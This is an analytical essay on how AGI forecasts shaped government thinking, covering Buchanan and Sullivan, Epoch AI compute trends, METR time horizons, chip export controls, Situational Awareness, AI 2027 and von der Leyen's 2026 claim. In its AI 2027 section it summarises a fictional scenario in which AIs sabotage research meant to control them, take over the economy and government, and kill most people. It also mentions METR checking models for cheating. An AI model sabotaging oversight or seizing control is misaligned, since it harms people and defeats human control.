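Buchanan's superiors had less time to read papers. He thought he had risen in the White House because he could explain AI crisply to people like the president and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who "have to manage the entire world". In mid-2025, Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI within the next couple of years was a distinct possibility. He said he had taken this possibility very seriously in office and built it into his planning assumptions. But he didn't think transformative AI was certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed.

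This is unusually good evidence of what a senior official believed and how he used the belief. Sullivan could plan for AGI without thinking it likely, as defence ministries plan for wars they don't expect. He gave no probability, though, and "a distinct possibility" could mean anything from about 10% to 50%.

Trend lines were only one of the influences on Sullivan. He had met the heads of all the frontier labs, technologists sceptical of AI, investors and academics. Demonstrations of language models early in his tenure "definitely made an impression", and seeing a capability live affected him differently from hearing about it. He had also heard from Buchanan and like-minded colleagues. Sullivan didn't say which of these mattered most, and it would be hard to tell.

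### Training compute and scaling laws

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. It puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold. Developers increased compute by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones, and the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year.

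Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for annual growth in compute. Compounded over six years, growth at the low end multiplies compute by about 4,000 and growth at the high end by about 47,000.

A scaling law connects this growth to performance. In the 2020 paper, the error in predicting the next word fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the error by roughly 11%. Under that formula, which later researchers revised, 10,000 times the compute would cut the error by only a little over a third.

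A model's error is a poor guide to its abilities, so the case for expecting AGI also depends on tests of what models can do. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many such tests. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature had gained 6 points a year. There was no matching jump in training compute, so much of the acceleration probably came from a change of method.

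Compute can't keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely, either. The length of training runs has risen about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year, though developers could make up the difference with more chips. The total supply of chips could then become the constraint. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has so far grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it, and they can't do that forever.

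### Benchmarks and METR's time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. Scores saturate because they can't go above 100%, and the limit is usually a bit lower if the answer key contains mistakes. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a much better model scores about the same. The graph of scores climbs steeply and then flattens because the test has become too easy, but an official looking at it could easily conclude that progress has stopped.

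METR tried to get round this by measuring models in units of human time, which have no maximum. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. For example, times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. There are about 230 tasks in some 80 families, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

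The model then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check for cases where it cheated. They fit a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Reading the same curve at 80% gives a shorter time.

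GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge that employees have about their own projects. But leaving out failed attempts may make hard tasks look shorter than they are. If these errors affect short and long tasks alike, they would matter less for the trend than for any one model's figure.

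According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled every 196.5 days across all models since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The post-2023 estimate was 165 days with METR's older set of tasks, so revising the test shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. An official who had based a date for AGI on the old figure would have had to move it earlier because of new tasks, not a new model.

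Even this measure has begun to saturate. Most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges, and the newer set has relatively few tasks that the best models can't do. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported no later update to the page as of October.

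### From an hour to a month

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour when Buchanan spoke to Klein. That horizon would have to double about 7.4 times for models to manage tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours.

That takes 4.3 years at one doubling every seven months, ending in mid-2029, a few months after Trump leaves office. It takes 2.5 years at one doubling every four months, ending in the autumn of 2027. Buchanan can't have relied on METR's graph, because the group didn't publish it until later that month. Still, the calculation shows that his date was reasonable for someone who trusted trend lines, and that it depended a good deal on which trend he chose.

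Later results favour the faster doubling rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 3.8 doublings beyond that, which would be reached in spring 2027 at the fast rate and spring 2028 at the slow one. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a careful forecast that quickly went out of date. The forecast gave a median of 24 hours for the best model at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15, and Opus 4.6 was already near 12 in February. But the forecaster doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks to test on and the human times for them are more often guesses.

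A model with a one-month horizon might still be well short of AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates, but from different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so the same model might manage a month of one kind of work and a few minutes of another.

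Reliability is another gap, since few employers would give a month's work to someone with an even chance of failing. METR says measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks than it has. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If so, dependable month-long work would arrive later than the calculation suggests, by however many doublings separate the 50% horizon from the more reliable one.

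The largest assumption is that the doubling will continue. METR tried a straight line and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better. That fit doesn't explain why the growth happened. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the recent speed partly to reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, which developers could expand quickly because it had used little of their compute. According to the post, growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of compute. Its median estimate was still three years to AGI, so its author evidently thought a slowdown might come too late to matter much.

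These graphs also have no agreed point at which AGI begins. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), a response to Klein's interview and others like it, the technology critic Max Read complained that AGI has no widely accepted, measurable definition. Buchanan's definition is clear enough in words, but someone still has to decide how many hours of software work correspond to "almost any cognitive task".

### The chip controls and the reporting threshold

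On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Buchanan and a small group of colleagues, including Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, had been pushing for this since 2021. They believed that computing power was central to AI and that the United States and its allies controlled the supply. Buchanan recalled that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope" at a time when most of the government was focused on COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

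Marcus argues that policies such as the chip controls rest "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI is near. Buchanan denies this and says the controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI. The government justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan for CSIS, observed that a legal justification need not include every reason officials had, and asked whether Buchanan had been thinking about more general models in 2022. Buchanan replied that he had long been convinced of their importance for national security, but declined to speak for his colleagues.

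Both men are probably partly right. The military uses were enough to get the policy through the government, and someone who expected no AGI this century could have supported it. But without the scaling laws, it's hard to see why this group would have spent more than a year on chips in 2021 and 2022. Their confidence in the trend seems to explain who pushed for the controls and when, even though the policy doesn't commit the government to a timeline.

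Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold for reporting. Companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the results of their safety tests. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that one chief executive had estimated that the reporting took about one employee-day a year. Trump has since revoked the order.

The threshold shows that officials accepted compute as a rough proxy for capability. Compute was convenient because a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. But the threshold includes no date for AGI, and because it is fixed, it soon becomes outdated when compute grows fivefold a year. A developer whose largest model used a twenty-fifth of the threshold would reach it in two years by keeping up with the trend. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26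 FLOP, five times the threshold.

Better methods also let developers get more out of the same compute, so a later model below the threshold may match an earlier one above it. *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, ChinaTalk's interview with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim, gives the example of a task that once took 500 hours of chip time and might now take 100. Officials also had trouble choosing the right measure for chips. Buchanan later wished that the 2022 controls had used performance density, a chip's performance relative to its size, which officials adopted in 2023.

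Expectations of growing compute may have affected planning most directly in power supply. In September 2024, Biden's chief of staff, the head of the National Economic Council and Sullivan met AI executives, chip companies, data-centre builders and utilities to discuss what was holding up construction, and the government then worked on issuing permits faster. Those officials were preparing for more compute, whatever they thought about AGI. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Klein's interview when it argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations became the "chief enabler" of the companies' race to AGI. That description is fair for the help with permits, but less so for an order that made companies hand over test results.

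### How independent the data are

Buchanan's evidence was easier to check than a chief executive's private warning, because anyone could read the scaling paper and other researchers could repeat its experiments on a smaller scale. But the paper came from OpenAI, and several of its authors later founded another developer. Buchanan disclosed in late 2025 that he was doing some advising for Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies. There is no sign that this work shaped his beliefs in 2020, but it is a reason to read his later accounts more carefully.

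Buchanan told ChinaTalk that lobbying was a major force in policy but that the facts had mostly won, citing the chip controls, which survived Nvidia's opposition. That example shows that the White House was willing to upset a very large company, but not that it was independent of American model developers, who stood to gain if Chinese rivals had fewer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* presents Buchanan's work on the controls as part of a wider story of influence by people with technology money. He had also been a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Helen Toner worked, so Congress and the White House were getting some of their advice from the same small centre.

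Epoch AI gathers and interprets its own data, but it also sells research and advice, and it advertises on its website that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it. A company that buys such research has some influence over which questions get answered, even if it has none over the answers. The bigger limitation is that developers often don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch AI has to estimate it and can only describe a training run as the "largest known". Dror Poleg, who republishes the series, warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change.

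METR depends less on what developers choose to publish. It times people on the tasks, runs the models and fits the curves itself, and it needs no confidential information to test a model already on sale. Developers still decide whether METR can test a model before release, and only they know how far their unreleased models are ahead of the public ones. Officials who rely on a graph of public models therefore learn about advances at the frontier late.

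Buchanan thought this was a new problem for Washington. He told CSIS that the Pentagon had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space and microprocessors, which had helped the government understand them better than many officials understood frontier AI. Companies were paying for AI development, and the government had "very little control" over what they released. It could buy or commission analysis of the trends, but it had to ask the companies for the most recent data.

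## Two insider essays: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Ben Buchanan formed his view of AI from scaling graphs that few officials would study. Two former OpenAI employees presented the same kind of evidence in essays that reached a much wider audience. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Both essays describe AI taking over AI research by 2027 and then improving very quickly. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*.

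### Aschenbrenner's count

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he meant by AGI. He measured progress in orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. For example, an algorithm that gets the same performance from a tenth of the compute adds one order of magnitude.

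He began by comparing GPT-2 (2019) with GPT-4 (2023). Epoch AI's estimates suggested that compute had grown 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He estimated that better algorithms had added another one or two. In his view, models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.

Aschenbrenner expected two or three more orders of magnitude from hardware and one to three from algorithms by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five in total, or 100,000-fold. That is a little generous, because the two trends he cited each add half an order of magnitude per year, or 10,000-fold together over four years. Reaching 100,000-fold would require either hardware growth at the top of his range or nearly five years of growth, which is about the time from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027.

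Aschenbrenner then added "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. In METR's tests, the model underlying GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of tasks on its own, 20% after OpenAI's further training, and nearly 40% with later training and better tools. Aschenbrenner thought models could still reason coherently for only the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning might extend this to months. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model three months later, so he was right at least about the direction of progress.

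The last step in his argument is the weakest. He reasoned that models had gone from preschooler to high-school student, so another jump of the same size would bring them level with experts. Unlike compute, which can be measured, school years are only an analogy, which he admitted was flawed. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams but still couldn't do some things they find easy. The trend lines don't show how many orders of magnitude lie between passing exams and doing a researcher's job.

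Aschenbrenner acknowledged large error bars. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out". He opened one chapter by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but later in it wrote, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", so an official could have come away with either claim.

Aschenbrenner also had a better argument, which doesn't depend on the 2027 date. People who don't know what AGI requires tend to spread their probabilities evenly over many years. He thought they should spread them over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead. He expected developers to get through about ten this decade and far fewer in the next, because the largest computing clusters might cost up to $1 trillion by 2030 and spending could not keep multiplying after that. So even someone very unsure what AGI requires should give this decade a large share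 of the probability, and if AGI hasn't arrived within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

The next chapter covers the step from AGI to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner assumed that a leading company would have tens of millions of chips in 2027, producing about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of nearly 200 million people. He reserved half of the chips for experiments, which left enough to run about 100 million automated researchers. They would increase research effort about a millionfold, but he expected only a tenfold speed-up, since experiments also need compute. He based the tenfold figure largely on finding it "hard to imagine" that the automated researchers couldn't use the compute ten times better than people do.

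### The story told in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar argument into a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Co-author Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument and is more compelling to read to the end.

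In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. A year later AI has almost fully automated coding, and China steals the company's best model. The AIs then improve themselves and reach superintelligence within about a year of automating coding. Signs emerge that the AIs are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control, and an employee leaks warnings about this to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down while China is only months behind.

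AI 2027 has two endings. If the committee keeps racing, the AIs gradually take over the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. If it slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and people survive. Lifland said he and his coauthors had tried to write a slowdown that would succeed even if making AI safe took a long time, but couldn't find a realistic one. In the published version, OpenBrain has only a few months to make its AI safe, and that turns out to be enough.

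### The timeline model and its critics

The story depends on how soon AI automates coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI agent that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

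In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizons. In March 2025, the best public model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 15 minutes, and they assumed that this length would double every 4.5 months. METR later estimated almost the same doubling time for the period since 2023.

Lifland and Jurkovic had less evidence on how far the horizon needed to grow. Lifland's median estimate was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Lifland was very unsure of his estimate, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

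They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon would therefore become infinite at the end of 2028, so any requirement would be met by then. Reaching Lifland's requirement of ten working years takes about 16 doublings. Before the model's other adjustments, those doublings would be complete in spring 2031 at a steady pace and in spring 2028 at the accelerating pace. The assumption of acceleration, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had few data points, thus moves the date by three years. They also argued by analogy that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day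 tasks, but they conceded that this might not hold for AI.

This is the weakest inference in the forecast, and critics noticed it. After one of them examined the model in detail, the forecasters withdrew one argument for accelerating growth and conceded that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not closely represent a typical run. They agreed that their figure for the highest possible score on a benchmark used in their second method was a guess, but considered guessing better than not fitting a curve.

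A bug in the code also made the model overestimate how much AI would speed up research along the way, which brought the median date forward by about nine months. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, a month after publication, moving the medians of his two methods from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

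Some of the sharpest disagreement came from inside the project. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* why an AI that does very well on eight-hour benchmark tasks might still be very far from a superhuman coder. For example, a benchmark gives the model feedback on how well it is doing, but real projects often don't. FutureSearch thought that learning to work without such feedback would take 18 months at 2024's rate of progress, while Lifland thought it would take six months and Jurkovic three.

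### Why 2027 was in the title

After allowing for factors outside their models, the forecasters gave median dates for a superhuman coder of 2028 (Jurkovic), 2030 (Lifland) and 2033 (FutureSearch). They also considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and still expect it later, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

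Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team mostly kept the dates. They used the forecasts on the website mainly to explain their reasoning after the fact.

The supplement included the medians from the start, but a reader of the story could easily have missed them. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the main page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

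### Readers in government

Vance made the remark in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview with the New York Times columnist Douthat published on 21 May. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Douthat. He didn't name the paper or the guest, but the guest was clearly Kokotajlo, whose interview with Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), had appeared six days earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was delighted and concluded in *AI #117* that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

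The interview is good evidence that the essay reached Vice President Vance, but not that it changed his timeline. He expected AI to change the economy relatively slowly, which is hard to reconcile with AI automating all cognitive work within two or three years. He compared AI to the cash machine, which didn't put bank tellers out of work, and thought truck drivers would end up with safer jobs and higher wages. He was more worried about teenagers befriending chatbots and about the collapse of cybersecurity, which he said could come "very soon".

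Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He may have taken this point from *AI 2027*, where the fictional committee faces the same dilemma. But he could also have reached it without the essay, because competition with China had dominated Washington's thinking about technology for years.

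The influence of *Situational Awareness* on any particular official is harder to trace. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it within weeks for readers including many people in Washington, calling it a "useful, eye-opening synthesis" of conversations in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner had also written with national security in mind. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes him saying that the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives". He predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project-style effort to build AGI. The resemblance suggests that he may have influenced the commissioners, but it doesn't show that they got the idea from him.

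### What the authors knew and what they stood to gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, so readers could assume that they had seen things outsiders hadn't. AI 2027 lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming, and that he was one of them. But he also wrote at the front of the essay that he had relied on public information, general knowledge of the field, his own ideas and "SF-gossip". Officials who valued the essay for its secrets were therefore mistaken about what it contained, though an insider's judgement about which rumours to believe has some value.

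Readers could check Kokotajlo's forecasting record. In August 2021 he published a scenario that anticipated broad controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. The scenario also got many things wrong, and its successes don't guarantee that his later forecasts will be right. But few people who brought timelines to officials had published anything comparable before ChatGPT.

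Leaving also made the two men seem more sincere. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. Critics who left risked losing their equity, as William Saunders had testified. Aschenbrenner, however, was fired. He says OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak.

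Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gains if he is right, and could gain for a while if he is wrong but persuasive, since investors who believe him will push up the price of the companies he expects to benefit. Someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 might well start such a fund, so it isn't evidence that he was exaggerating. But he can't be treated as someone who gave up money to deliver a warning, and officials who read his call for vast new data centres and power plants should have known about the fund.

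### How the forecasts have held up

Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year away. By mid-2025, investment in AI, chip production and electricity use had grown roughly as he forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, while he forecast at least 100 times as much by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* forecast faster growth, and in its section on late 2025, a model called Agent-1 uses 200 times as much compute as GPT-4.

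*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had co-written. By July they had raised this to about 75%. The lower figure would put the jump from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. The result depends on the averaging method, since counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

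Their timelines had lengthened during 2025 but then began to shorten. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

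The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, six weeks after Kokotajlo gave senators even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. A company with this system would do better using it alone than employing the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

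Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic published five days earlier. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from 15, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. That gives

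1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7,

so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given it less than a 4% chance, and they could not work out with any confidence where the model had gone wrong.

The 1.7 figure is too uncertain to support the forecast built on it. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be between 1.08 and 2.5, and at the low end AI would hardly be speeding up research. The 80% share is an acknowledged guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

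Simple extrapolations gave similar dates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher, between July 2027 and mid-2028. But two of them used Anthropic's figures on how much of its own work it had automated and people's own reports of how much AI helped them. Lifland and colleagues warned that the self-reports might be too optimistic.

The METR report affected other forecasters too. Mowshowitz (2026) collected several revised timelines in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also noted that many people remained sceptical.

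## Von der Leyen's 2025 claim about human-level reasoning

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the Commission now expected this "already next year". Her case is unusual because her staff had to explain in writing where one of her timelines came from. Officials rarely even volunteer the name of something they have read, as Vance did.

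The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked what the claim was based on. The Commission named four people, three of whom ran companies that build AI or sell the chips for it.

### The budget speech and the Paris speech

Von der Leyen's forecast took up two sentences of *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She was arguing that the next EU budget should be more flexible, because 90% of the current one was allocated from the start and less than 4% was available for surprises. AI was her first example of a surprise and natural disasters were her second, though floods alone would have supported the same argument. She then said that it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, which is an odd thing to say straight after a prediction for the following year.

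The speech is therefore weak evidence that the Commission was planning around human-level AI in 2026. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is somewhat better evidence because it is a policy document. According to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), the plan anticipated that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" that matched human capabilities. However, the passage gives no year, and a leap "towards" AGI might not reach it.

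Von der Leyen had been more careful three months before the budget conference. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. She was accurately reporting other people's opinions. In May she said "we" instead of "some", and added that the Commission used to expect this in 2050. The forecast had barely changed, from early 2026 to some time in 2026, but she stated it more firmly.

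It is possible that something persuaded her between February and May. A speechwriter tidying up a good line could have produced the same change.

### What the Commission disclosed

EU law gives people the right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15, to about six weeks in total. It used the extension in an unrelated case documented in AsktheEU's *AI Act presentation* (2025). The ICCL waited about three months, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian report critical of the Commission.

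In its answer, the Commission attributed the estimate to its departments' professional knowledge and to scientific literature. The experts it cited were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio.

Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that the Commission supplied quotations as well as names, but neither Combs nor L'Indipendente reproduces the quotations. Taken together, the four men's best-known public statements before the speech don't support "next year". Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Huang said in March 2024 that within about five years AI would pass any test people could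 set for it, though he thought other definitions of human-level intelligence were harder to put a date on. Bengio told US senators in 2023 that human-level intelligence might be a few years or a couple of decades away.

If the Commission relied on statements like these, von der Leyen did roughly what Senator Blumenthal had done with his witnesses, taking the earliest date and leaving out the qualification. In her defence, all four were talking about AI that matches people, or something close to it, while she said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which has to happen first. Someone who thought AGI was likely by 2029 could reasonably have expected AI to be approaching human reasoning in 2026.

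The 2050 figure is harder to trace because none of the published accounts of the disclosure gives a source for it. It is plausible for the period when the EU was negotiating the budget. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 expected machines to outperform people at every task by around 2060, and they would have given an earlier date for machines merely approaching human reasoning. But there is no sign that anyone at the Commission held a view about 2050 in 2019 or 2020, and "we thought" may have meant only "people used to think". Without a dated statement from that time, the speech doesn't establish that the Commission's own timeline shortened by 24 years.

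The reply may not show where the forecast for 2026 came from. The ICCL noticed that at least one of the reply's links had come from ChatGPT and filed a complaint about transparency with the European Ombudsman, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. A Commission spokesperson answered that staff use AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight". Somebody seems to have used a chatbot to find a source, possibly only after the request arrived. In that case, the Commission disclosed support it had found after the speech, and the speechwriter could have got the forecast from a briefing, a newspaper or a conversation in Paris.

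The remaining part of the answer, the "professional knowledge" of Commission staff, may be the most accurate, but nobody outside the Commission can check it.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within a week it had more than 200 signatures. The signatories came from fields including computer science, cognitive science and sociology. They asked her to retract her claim about human-level reasoning, to evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently, and to seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

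In an extract reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, they called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and said it rested on marketing driven by "profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They also thought she was feeding a speculative bubble. Their best point was that the Commission is a regulator whose staff have to judge whether AI companies' claims about their products are true, which becomes harder once their president has repeated one of those claims as her own.

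The letter names Amodei, Huang and Altman but omits Bengio, which makes the Commission's sourcing look worse than it was. Bengio runs no AI company and has spent years warning about the technology. He is a poor source for the "next year" claim, but the scientists didn't make that argument. The letter also asks too much in seeking a formal proof of when a technology will arrive. Nobody can provide one, and some of the signatories presumably hold long timelines without one.

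Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who runs a laboratory on AI accountability in Dublin, both supported the letter. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they tried to show that such claims cost money. They pointed to the language about AGI in the AI Continent plan, the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and an in-house chatbot that would cost the Commission about €7 million over three years. The plan is a fair example, but the other two are weaker, since a government could want more data centres and a staff chatbot even if it thought AGI was fifty years away.

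A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not forecasting human-level AI for 2026 (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The spokesperson said its point was that AI was advancing "faster than older forecasts suggested" and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

The spokesperson's account is half right, but it describes a more sensible statement than the one von der Leyen made. She did say "approach", and several people who repeated the claim made it stronger. MLex's summary used "reach" instead, and the headline on Combs's article mentions superintelligence, which she hadn't brought up. But she also said "we expect this to happen already next year", which is a prediction in the ordinary sense of the word.

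The Commission could also have supported that more sensible sentence with the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which was much better evidence than the executives' remarks. If von der Leyen had told the conference that researchers' forecasts had moved thirteen years closer since the last budget, she would have made the same case for flexibility and given the scientists much less to complain about.

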